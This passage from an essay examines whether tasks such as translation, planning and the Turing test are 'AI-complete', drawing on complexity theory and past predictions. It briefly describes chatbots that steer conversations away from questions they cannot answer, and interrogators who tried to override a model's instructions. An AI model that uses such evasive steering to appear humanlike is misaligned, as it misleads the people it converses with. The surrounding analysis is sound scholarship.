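Complexity theorists have to exclude this trick from their own definitions. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Suppose a problem counted as P-complete if it was in P and every other problem in P reduced to it in polynomial time. Every problem in P would then qualify, because the reduction could ignore the oracle and solve the original problem itself. One common remedy is to limit the reduction's working memory to about log *n* bits for an input of length *n*, which is too little to store the input. Aaronson's general lesson is that completeness is meaningless unless the reductions are weaker than the class itself, or theorists at least have reason to believe they are.

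Yampolskiy allows any polynomial-time conversion, so his definition passes Aaronson's test only if people can solve some problems that polynomial-time machines cannot. Anyone who thinks the brain is an efficient computer will doubt this, because on that view an efficient program for everything people can do exists, even if nobody has written it yet. A conversion could then run this program and solve the original problem itself, so even sorting photographs by brightness would be AI-complete. The definition therefore separates hard human tasks from easy ones only if efficient human-level AI is impossible. This is a problem for a theory meant to help people build such AI.

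The obvious fix is to allow only very simple conversions. The reductions to question answering and to the open depot still work under this restriction, because a program can paste a question into a fixed template with almost no memory and without understanding the question. It is less clear whether the reduction to speech still works, because a program must partly understand a sentence to know how to pronounce "lead", though it could spell the word out instead.

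### Contrived mornings and ordinary ones

Even with simple conversions, the depot reduction relies on notes that customers don't write. It shows that a planner that can handle every possible morning could answer any question, but not how hard a depot's actual mornings are. Von Ahn's definition averages over the cases that actually arise, so under it a program could ignore every riddle and still solve the problem if riddles are rare enough.

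*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that general competence exists only relative to a stated set of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a limit on resources. On this account, a claim of general intelligence is ill-posed if it leaves out the distribution. A planner could, without contradiction, count as generally competent on last year's mornings but not on all conceivable mornings.

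The paper also shows that small changes in the distribution can alter the conclusion, and a depot's owner can't assume it will stay the same. If customers learn that the vans answer riddles, they may start sending more of them, and a rival could send strange notes to cause delays. Worst-case results matter much more when someone who wants the system to fail chooses the inputs.

NP-completeness has the same limitation. In the abstract of a 1999 talk, the AI researcher Ginsberg called NP-complete problems "typically easy and almost always tractable" in practice. He recommended approximating the computational problems of intelligence with NP-complete ones, though he admitted that the approximations are awkwardly large for realistic problems. A depot follows this advice if its staff do the open part of the work and leave the closed part to a solver.

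Real Turing tests are also easier than the worst case. A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot with a long list of canned answers, won the Loebner Prize for the most humanlike program in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe how programs built for this contest tend to steer the conversation away from questions they can't answer. Such a program would be useless for the reduction, which needs a machine that answers whatever the judge asks.

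In principle, a list of canned answers could handle even the worst cases. Aaronson assumes, generously, that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. The number of possible conversations is then finite, and a table could list each one with the next reply. A program could pass the test by looking up its replies in this table. A similar table could contain a plan for every depot morning of limited length, including those with riddles.

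Nobody could build these tables. Even if conversations were limited to 100 letters and spaces, the table would need about 27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³ rows, more than the roughly 10¹²² bits that Aaronson cites as the cosmological limit for any observable process. But the tables show that a reduction doesn't establish how a solver works. Any program small enough to run may have to reason much as people do. Aaronson sees little hope of proving even that a program that passes the test must be large or slow, because theorists can't yet prove much better-defined conjectures, such as P ≠ NP.

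### Getting one ability out of another

Some critics doubt that reductions between human tasks are available at all. In his working notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also writes about machine learning, asks what else people could do with perfect solutions to standard problems. He finds that such solutions help surprisingly little, even with closely related tasks. A perfect image classifier can't necessarily find where one object in a picture ends and the next begins. A program that finds those boundaries in still pictures may fail on video, where objects can flicker in and out between frames.

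Machine translation is a harder case for Nielsen, because people have often proposed it as AI-complete. He grants that translating a novel excellently takes a great deal of understanding, including a sense of what the author expected readers to think about the characters. He then imagines a system that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly, and supposes that it understands the mathematics. We still might not be able to ask it questions or get it to prove a theorem, because it only turns text in one language into text in another. He sums this up as "interface matters" and doubts that any narrowly scoped problem is AI-complete.

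In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) treats translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. He argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world while its task stays narrow. If so, the knowledge a task requires is a poor guide to what else the system can do.

A related complaint is that people who call a task AI-complete rarely write down a reduction. They observe that the task and general intelligence are both very hard, and treat the two as equivalent. Nobody seems to have shown in detail, for example, how to turn a system with perfect command of language into one that proves theorems. Yampolskiy did write down some reductions, but mostly between tasks that already consist of questions and answers.

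The best reply to Nielsen is that a system which takes arbitrary text can be asked for anything. Trazzi and Yampolskiy explain the completeness of the Turing test this way, saying that one can restate most problems of interest in AI as questions to the machine. This seems right for question answering, and Nielsen's objection doesn't apply there because the user can already ask for a proof. But the correct output also has to depend on the answer to the question in the text, as the order of departure does at the depot. A spam filter takes arbitrary text too, but if someone emails it a question about prime numbers, it will only mark the message as harmless.

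Translation can meet this condition too, with some contrivance. A passage might say that a table and a desk stood by the window, and that "it" in the last sentence means the table if 1,591 is prime and the desk if it isn't. The last sentence is "It was broken." A translator working into French must choose between *elle*, for *la table*, and *il*, for *le bureau*. Since 1,591 = 37 × 43, the correct word is *il*. A translator that never made a mistake on any text could therefore answer yes-or-no questions, including mathematical ones, if human translators could work out the answers.

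Nielsen could fairly respond that mathematics books don't contain such passages. A system could translate every mathematics book ever written without an error and still choose the wrong pronoun here. The disagreement is therefore about what "perfect" means. Translation gives access to many other abilities if it must be correct on every possible text, but he is probably right that it may give access to very few if it only has to be correct on the texts people actually want translated.

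### What the reductions imply for the two claims

A reduction is direct evidence for the sufficiency claim because it is a procedure for using one system to do other tasks. For the open depot, the procedure is explicit and so simple that the ability to do those tasks must come from the planner. However, it covers only tasks that someone can put into text. A planner that can answer every written question may still be unable to drive a van, and Aaronson notes that one could strengthen the Turing test by adding vision, handwriting or sport.

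A reduction alone doesn't show that a task needs general intelligence, though people sometimes assume it does. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a way for an inventor to prove that she has built a human-level AI without revealing how it works. Her system would solve an AI-complete problem on a scale that all of humanity couldn't manage, such as describing 100 billion random images in two minutes. He takes AI-completeness to mean that only a person or a human-level machine could solve the problem. But his definition requires only that other problems convert into it, which doesn't rule out a specialised program that describes images very well. He also doesn't prove that describing images is AI-complete, and reports only that experts believed image understanding was.

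A reduction can support the necessity claim if we also assume that no specialised system could answer every question people can answer. Then no specialised system could plan for every possible depot morning, because a fixed form of words would turn such a planner into a system that answers all those questions. The assumption is close to true by definition if general intelligence means being able to do a wide range of tasks, but it is substantial and unproven if general intelligence means working in a particular way, as the lookup tables show.

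The necessity claim is therefore fairly secure for a planner that must follow every note anyone could write. The reduction supports neither claim for a planner that only has to keep an ordinary depot running, because that planner can ignore the notes the recipe depends on.

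## What complexity theory says about planning problems

Planning an ordinary morning's work can be very hard to compute, even when the customers' notes are easy to understand. Proofs that a planning problem is "intractable" concern how fast the work of solving it grows as the instances get larger. They don't measure how much a planner has to know, so they don't show that the problem requires great intelligence.

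Theorists sort problems into classes, each of which contains the one before. PSPACE comes after P (quick to solve) and NP (quick to check), and holds the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXPTIME allows exponential time to solve a problem, and NEXP allows exponential time to check a proposed solution. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that nobody knows whether P, NP and PSPACE differ. Theorists have proved, however, that P is smaller than EXPTIME. An optimisation problem can be fitted into this scheme by setting a threshold and asking, for example, whether any round takes less than 80 minutes.

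### Routes and schedules

Finding the shortest round trip through a list of stops, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. Scheduling is also NP-hard, even in some very simple forms. Deciding whether repair jobs can be divided between two mechanics so that both finish at the same time is equivalent to the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and is NP-complete.

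Good solvers can find the shortest round trip without checking every route. University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that Waterloo researchers found the shortest walk around 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer. Checking routes one by one would take far longer, because even a round trip with 20 stops has 19!/2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that checks all 21!/2 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ routes at 800 million a second.

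Their solver uses the *cutting-plane method*. For example, suppose a van has six stops, three on each side of a river. Any two stops on the same side are 8 minutes apart, and any two on opposite sides are 20 minutes apart. The solver gives each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, for how much of that link the route uses. The values of the links at each stop must add up to 2, because a route arrives once and leaves once. The fastest choice under this rule is two separate triangles, one on each side of the river, which take 6 × 8 = 48 minutes in total. Two triangles aren't a round trip, but every round trip also follows the rule, so no round trip takes less than 48 minutes.

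The solver then adds another rule that every round trip obeys: the links across the river must add up to at least 2. The fastest choice of links now takes 4 × 8 + 2 × 20 = 72 minutes. Since a real round trip also takes 72 minutes, it must be the shortest, and the solver has proved this without comparing the 60 possible routes.

On larger problems the solver adds many more rules. When these stop helping, it splits the problem into routes that use a certain link and routes that don't. In 2025 the Waterloo researchers and their colleagues used this method to prove that they had found the shortest walking route to 81,998 Korean bars. The number of possible routes has more than 367,000 digits. The work took about 44 years of processor time over three months, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The solver had handled a 2,141-stop tour on its default settings, but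 the researchers kept adjusting it while it ran on their largest problems. Hardness can therefore make expert judgement valuable even in a closed task, although the judgement here was about how to search faster and required no knowledge of bars.

### Sequences of actions

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied *classical planning*, in which the planner knows the full starting state and every action works as described. An instance of the problem lists conditions that can be true or false, the goals, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. For example, "put parcel 7 in van 2" might have the precondition that both are at the depot and the postcondition that the parcel is in the van.

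Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This remains true even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions, so the hardness doesn't come from complicated actions.

Some planning problems are difficult partly because even the shortest plan is extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

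A computer can test whether there is a plan of up to about a million moves without using much memory. It picks a possible halfway state, then checks whether half the moves are enough to reach that state and the other half are enough to get from there to the goal. It does each check by halving again. After 20 halvings it is down to single moves, so it never has to store more than about 20 halfway states at once, although it may have to try an enormous number of them.

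Some restrictions make planning easier. If no action ever makes a condition false, no action needs repeating, so plans are short and the problem is only NP-complete. If actions have no preconditions, the problem is in P. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks into given towers is also in P, because one can always put every block on the table and build the towers from the bottom up, but finding the plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard. A depot owner who accepts any workable plan may therefore have a much easier problem than one who wants the best plan.

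### What the planner can see

Real actions don't always work. A *Markov decision process* models this by having each action lead to various next states with known probabilities and rewards. The planner needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the action for each situation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding the best policy is in P if the planner always sees the current state. But the input must list every state, and 20 true-or-false conditions already make over a million states.

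If the planner sees only part of the state, as when a dispatcher knows that a van is late but not why, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the planner sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier. A planner who sees nothing has far fewer policies to choose from. Ten blind choices between two actions allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If a yes-or-no report arrives between choices, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories of reports, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited preparation, a planner probably couldn't compute the best decisions quickly when they were needed.

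Planning is harder still when several agents have separate observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, at least when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it even if P equals NP. This holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state.

The proof uses the problem of tiling a huge square floor under rules about which tiles may lie side by side. Each agent learns one location and must name the tile that goes there. Neither knows the other's location, so to be sure that their answers will fit together, they must agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole floor. If the floor is a billion tiles wide, its width can be written in 30 binary digits, but the agreed tiling must cover 10¹⁸ tiles.

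If the agents can share everything they see at every step, the problem becomes a single-planner problem again. A depot can come close to this by giving its drivers phones.

Chess generalised to an n×n board is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can play it perfectly. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein announced the exponential lower bound in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (1981). The number of possible moves doesn't explain the difficulty. Fraenkel points out that nim, in which players take counters from piles, can have more moves than chess and still has a very easy winning strategy.

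The winning strategy in Nim is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column (Costa, 2018, *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*). From piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), a player takes two from the first pile, leaving 001, 100 and 101. This works for piles of any size. Costa gives a different reason why chess is hard, which is that a game on a growing board has no limit on its length.

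### Hard to compute or hard to write down

These results all concern closed problems, and none of them is about intelligence. Reading the note "round the side please, not like last time" is an open task. It is difficult because the reader has to know what people mean by "the side", what happened last time and why the customer minded, but it doesn't require searching a vast set of combinations. A large language model may perform billions of arithmetic operations to read the note, but that number grows modestly with the note's length. Whether a task is open or closed is therefore separate from how hard it is to compute.

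| | Easy to compute | Hard to compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed task** | Finding the fastest drive between two addresses on a given road map | Loading parcels of known weight into the fewest vans |
| **Open task** | Working out from a customer's note where to leave a parcel | Finding the best plan for the day after the police close the main road |

The claim that general intelligence is necessary is plausible only for tasks in the bottom row. It is not much stronger for tasks further to the right, because a solver can do the heavy computing once someone has settled which facts matter.

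Computational hardness is also a poor reason to call for general intelligence, because it limits every solver. If no fast method exists for loading every possible set of parcels, a generally intelligent system doesn't have one either. Neither do people, and a driver with 20 addresses settles for a decent route that may not be the best. Bylander argues similarly that an intractable theory of the mind can't explain intelligence, because no creature has time for intractable computations. When people plan, they aren't solving PSPACE-complete problems in full.

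### Methods that work on everything

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Liron (2023) proposes *goal-completeness* as a definition of generality. An AI is goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and choose actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Liron models this definition on the universal Turing machine, a single computer that can run any program.

Liron expects goal-complete AI to displace specialised AI, much as general-purpose chips replaced the special circuits that manufacturers once built for each video game. Manufacturers now put such chips even into microwave ovens, although a microwave's timer doesn't require a universal computer. Similarly, if general AI systems become cheap and convenient, they may run many depots that a specialised system could have run. A computer engineer who commented on the post expected the opposite for machines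 with real control, because engineers prefer simple parts that they can test and would cut a general AI down to a narrow one first.

Another commenter objected that goal-completeness makes no sense as a rigorous concept because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. The theorem is that no search method does better on average than blind search if the sets of options and scores are finite and the objective is equally likely to be any assignment of scores to options.

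Suppose there are three plans, each either good or bad, and a manager has time to try two. The plans can turn out in eight ways, and whichever two she tries, at least one is good in six of them. If the first is bad, the second is good in exactly half of the remaining cases, so she has learned nothing from the failure. The same holds for any number of plans, so a machine that acts at random does as well as a superintelligence when averaged over all conceivable goals.

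The theorem is correct, but it has very little bearing on depots. The 190 travel times between pairs of stops determine the lengths of all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes through 20 stops. Swapping two stops on a route changes only a few of the travel times that make up its length, so a good route is a useful guide to finding a better one. In almost all the objectives that the theorem averages over, the lengths of different routes are unrelated. The commenter conceded much the same point, that the goals people care about are a tiny subset and that progress in AI consists of getting good at those.

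The commenter's second, more serious objection to the definition is that a machine that tries random actions forever will eventually reach any goal it can reach at all, so it might count as goal-complete. Liron replied that very slow or very weak steering is a degenerate case. The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "effectively", which needs a measure of speed.

Achille and Soatto (2025) put this in mathematical form in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They start from *universal search*, a method due to Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff that works on any task where a program can check a proposed solution. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to shorter ones, until one produces a solution that passes the check. If the best specialised program *A* for the task is ℓ(*A*) bits long and takes time *T*_A, universal search takes at most 2^ℓ(*A*) × *T*_A.

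Universal search's guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it is only relative to the best specialised program, and on a structureless objective that program is itself slow or enormously long. The factor 2^ℓ(*A*) also makes the bound impractically large on ordinary tasks. If *A* is 100 bits long, about the size of a 12-letter word stored as text, and runs in a thousandth of a second, the bound for universal search is about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. Any real route planner is far longer than 100 bits, which makes the factor larger still.

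Learning can shrink this factor. If the system has learned reusable pieces of program from past tasks, it may be able to describe *A* in 20 bits instead of 100, and the bound falls to about 17 minutes. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the past data share with the solution, so the 80 bits saved here correspond to a speed-up of 2⁸⁰. With unlimited time, a system could solve every checkable task by brute force without learning anything. They therefore want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, since accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system used insight or exhaustive search.

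Their theory assumes that a checker exists, which they admit is narrow. A program can check whether a load fits into the vans, but nobody has a program that checks whether a driver has understood the note. Universal search can't start on such a task until somebody turns it into a closed task or the system learns what counts as success.

*The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by examining the definition of general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem. If "any problem" has no restriction, it includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. If one restricts the problems enough for a solver to be possible, the meaning of the definition depends entirely on the restriction. The paper therefore defines general competence relative to a stated set of tasks and limits on computing, memory, training examples, time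 and tool use.

For a depot, the set might be the mornings that could occur there, with a plan due by 7:15. Random action and universal search both miss the deadline. The paper's criticism of claims of general intelligence that omit such details seems a little harsh, since most people who use the phrase mean ordinary human tasks at roughly human speed. But the criticism is fair when applied to the necessity claim, which is hard to test until someone specifies how wide a range of tasks counts as general.

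### A claimed proof that learning can't produce AGI

Some researchers have tried to use complexity theory to show that human-level AI is out of reach. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have formally proved that creating it by learning from human data is intractable. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails.

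The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has a method for turning examples of human behaviour into a program. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and the examples come from a probability distribution *D*. The program must stay within a given length and choose suitable behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. The method needs to find such a program only with modest probability. A proof that nobody can meet such mild demands efficiently would be striking.

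Van Rooij and colleagues then reduce a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which is known to be intractable, to Dr Ingenia's. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the input is a set of items with yes-or-no labels. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to say which. Dr Ingenia's method would make this easy, because one could give it the labelled items and check whether the resulting program does better than chance. They argue that, since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no efficient method of her kind can exist.

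Guerzhoy objects that *D* means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it means any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including those that have nothing to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary labels. To rule this out, the paper would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and reduce the hard problem to that, and it does neither.

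He also points out that the same proof would work for learning to tell light pictures from dark ones by their average brightness, which is trivially easy and almost the same as the photographer's task.

A defender could reply that human behaviour contains hard cases too, because people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption methods whose output nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They generally use pen and paper, and if the data include the written working, the learning problem may become much easier. The defender would also have to show that the unlearnable cases matter, since a dispatcher can do the job well without being able to predict encrypted messages.

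The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Language models also predict what people will write far better than chance, which suggests that at least this part of human behaviour is nothing like the worst case. But Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning from data can produce AGI, and some narrower intractability result may still be true.

### Whether hardness limits what AI can do

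Other writers accept that human-level AI is possible but expect computational hardness to keep it from achieving much more than people do. The essayist Gwern rejects this view in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which responds mainly to the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then design one only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, about 70% of its own level, so there would be no runaway improvement.

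The general argument, as Gwern reconstructs it, is that most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, and that no agent can solve hard problems unless they are small. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gain only slightly more from doing so, and change little in the long run. Gwern considers each of these steps questionable or false.

Gwern's best evidence is against the first link. The hardness results are about exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* reports a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is provably within 0.0471% of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go are provably hard when generalised to boards of any size, yet programs beat every human player on the standard boards without playing perfectly. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's point that machines wouldn't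 need to solve NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect methods than people have.

Gwern also argues that faster hardware and better code can let one agent handle much larger problems than another. How much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a thousand times more computing power allows a problem about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with every extra stop on a route, the same increase allows only about ten more stops. On problems of that second kind, approximation helps far more than extra computing power.

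Most of these ways around hardness are also open to specialised systems, so they give no reason to think that hard planning problems need general intelligence. The exception is changing the problem itself. Gwern notes that people can do this, as when a warehouse puts lines or barcode tags on its floor so that the robots always know where they are. The tags bring a partly observed problem much closer to a fully observed one, which in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's terms is a move from PSPACE-complete towards P. But a solver that plans the robots' movements can't suggest the tags unless someone has already listed them among its possible actions.

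## Past predictions about AI-complete tasks and how they turned out

Someone who calls a task AI-complete is predicting that no specialised system will ever do it, and that machines will do it only once they have general intelligence. People have made such predictions since the 1980s, and machines have since done many of the tasks they named.

One of the plainest forecasts appears in *AUTOMAN*, an April 2012 paper by Barowy, Curtsinger and other computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts. They named vision, motion planning (working out how a robot or vehicle can move without hitting anything) and natural language understanding as tasks at which people were far better than computers. They wrote that most researchers expected these "AI-complete" tasks to stay beyond computers for the foreseeable future, but cited only Shahaf and Amir's theoretical paper. That paper isn't a survey,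 so it is weak evidence of what most researchers thought.

They acted on the forecast by building a system that lets a program hire people for the steps it can't do itself. In their demonstration, a program hired three workers to pick which of five cartoon characters didn't belong with the others. It started with three because three people choosing at random would all agree only 4% of the time (5 × 0.2³ = 0.04). The three disagreed, so the program hired more. Getting the final answer, SpongeBob SquarePants, took 70 minutes and cost 36 cents. A language model now answers such a question in seconds for less than a cent.

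The table compares eight claims with what happened later. Several come from the list of candidates that Yampolskiy compiled, mostly from other people's work, and published in the same month as *AUTOMAN*. He cites a 2005 paper by Roberto Navigli and Paola Velardi for the claim about choosing word senses, such as deciding whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. The claim about driving comes from Elon Musk, who said in a 2022 interview that self-driving cars required solving AI for the real world. "General-purpose" here means only that one system does many different tasks, as large language models do, and doesn't imply that the system has general intelligence.

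| Task | Who made the claim | What later did the task | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Jargon File (1991), Shapiro (1992) | Image classifiers (by 2015), for a fixed list of categories; later, language models that accept pictures | Specialised, then general-purpose |
| Translation | Yampolskiy (2012) | Neural translation programs (from 2016); later, language models | Specialised, then general-purpose |
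| Choosing word senses | Navigli and Velardi (2005) | Networks trained on dictionary senses (about 2020); later, language models | Specialised, then general-purpose |
| Reading distorted text | Von Ahn and colleagues (2003) | Text-reading programs (2003 to 2014) | Specialised |
| Turing test | Yampolskiy (2012) | GPT-4.5 and other language models (from 2025), in short conversations | General-purpose |
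| Programming | Yampolskiy (2012), as AI-hard | Language models, for many assignments | General-purpose |
| Driving | Musk (2022) | Waymo's driverless taxis (from 2020), in limited areas | Specialised |
| Foreign policy | Yampolskiy (2012), citing Mallery | Nothing yet; Cicero (2022) negotiates in a board game | Specialised |

### Where specialised systems were enough

CAPTCHAs give the clearest result, because von Ahn and colleagues had defined exactly what counted as solving one. In 2003, the year they published their definition, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik described a program that could read, with 92% accuracy, a CAPTCHA used by Yahoo. In 2014 Google reported that a network design it had developed to read house numbers in street photographs could also read Google's own hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Neither program could hold a conversation or plan a delivery round, so reading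 distorted text does not require general intelligence.

The case that translation and choosing between word senses are AI-complete looked stronger. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who argued in 1960 that translators need knowledge of the world to resolve ambiguities. His best-known example is a child's toy box found "in the pen". A reader knows that this pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but a bilingual dictionary doesn't give the sizes of objects.

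Davis and Marcus found similar failures in Google Translate in June 2015. It translated "The electrician is working" into German correctly, using the verb for labouring. When they inserted "that came to fix the telephone" after "electrician", it used the verb for machines, so the German meant that the electrician was functioning properly. The program relied on which words tend to appear close together. The following year Google began to replace it with neural networks that took the whole sentence into account, and translations improved a great deal, although the networks still did nothing but translate.

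By about 2020, neural networks trained to choose a word's dictionary sense were right roughly 80% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agree. They were built on language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so their knowledge was broad, but their only output was a choice of sense. This fits Drexler's point about broad knowledge and narrow tasks.

The forecast about vision began to fail within months. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won, by a wide margin, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on the same task than a person who had practised. Something similar happened with face matching. Yampolskiy mentions a cheque-cashing company that paid people to compare a customer's face with an earlier photograph, which was thought to be more accurate than any biometric system.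 Many phones now unlock by matching their owner's face.

Specialised systems have had a more qualified success in driving. Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to other cities. Its system plans the cars' motion many times a second, so it does one of the three tasks that the Massachusetts researchers named. But it works only in areas Waymo has prepared for, and a car that can't interpret a scene, such as an oddly marked road closure, can request advice from a remote worker. In Shahaf and Amir's terms, the human effort is small but isn't zero, and those few requests may cover most of the open part of the task. Waymo's success refutes the claim that driving needs general intelligence when the car is in a prepared city and has occasional help. Musk was talking about cars that could drive anywhere, and for those the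 claim is still undecided.

Nobody has built a machine that conducts foreign policy, but Meta's Cicero learned to negotiate in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers. The players bargain in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they can break any promise. Each turn, Cicero predicted what the others would do, partly from their messages to it. It then used a search procedure to choose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to win support for them. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

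Bargaining in Diplomacy, the game Cicero plays, is a much more closed task than one might have thought before Cicero, even though the players use ordinary language. The rulebook sets out the map, the legal moves and the conditions for winning, and almost everything the players say is about those. A system built in the same way might bargain with neighbouring depots over spare vans, if someone had first listed the possible trades. A foreign minister has no such list, and Mallery's warning about using AI programs for critical defence decisions was about that situation.

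### What the Turing test results show

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first experiments in which machines passed the three-party Turing test. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes says which is the person. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should mistake the machine for the person about half the time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned in 1,023 games.

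In Turing tests, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56% when the prompt told the models to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The figures fell to 36% and 38% when the prompt gave only some background information and told the models that they were in a Turing test and should seem human. GPT-4o, with a similar minimal prompt, got 21%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, got 23%.

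Some critics thought five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. GPT-5 got 59%, LLaMa-3.1 got 56% and ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time helped people recognise ELIZA but not the language models.

A machine has more difficulty passing as human when it is compared directly with a person than when it is judged alone. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier two-party study in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a machine. The 70% figure sometimes treated as Turing's pass mark comes from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000. It would be a very lenient pass mark, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators recognised even ELIZA only 77% of the time.

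Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted in advance that a model would do worse in Finnish, which has less training text than English and an everyday spoken form that differs a lot from the written one. The prediction was wrong. In 36 games with no time limit, judges identified ChatGPT 5.2 correctly 17 times and incorrectly 16 times, and were undecided in the other three. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be as high as about two-thirds. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and those who judged by language were wrong more often than right.

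These results don't bear much on Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. His reduction requires a machine that answers whatever the judge asks, but Jones and Bergen report that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of being human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which is no longer the same as how intelligent it is.

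More demanding judges might get different results. In a study of rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model got the slang and the facts right but gave unconvincing answers about fear and the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were unusually accurate, though few tried either.

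### Abilities that arrived together

The most recent successes arrived together, as Shapiro and Mueller would have expected and as the sufficiency claim predicts. The same language models that imitate people in conversation also translate, choose word senses, describe pictures and write programs. In 2012, Yampolskiy wrote that no program could turn ordinary descriptions into working code outside very restricted areas. Language models now do this for a wide range of tasks.

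Another explanation is that the models' training text contained examples of all these tasks. Translations, computer programs and conversations are common on the internet, and a network trained to predict all of them may learn each one independently. Training a system on a single task and checking whether the other abilities appear could distinguish the two explanations. Google's translation networks came close to this experiment. They translated well but couldn't write programs, so translation of that quality isn't sufficient for the other abilities. Defenders of the sufficiency claim can still argue that perfect translation would be, but nobody has a system to test this on.

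GPT-4o, a smaller piece of evidence, could already translate and write programs when it did no better than ELIZA at seeming human. Its failure seems to have had more to do with its instructions than its abilities, since adopting a persona helped GPT-4.5 so much. So even in a system with many skills, one skill doesn't automatically produce another, and the user may have to know what to ask for.

If these models lack general intelligence, programming and short conversations never needed it. If they have it, the necessity claim still stands for those tasks, but only because nobody has built a system without general intelligence that can do them. Nobody may ever build one, since there is little reason to develop a specialised programming system once a general-purpose model does the work. The older tasks were a better test because researchers spent years building specialised systems for them before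 general-purpose models were available.

### Whether the bar moved

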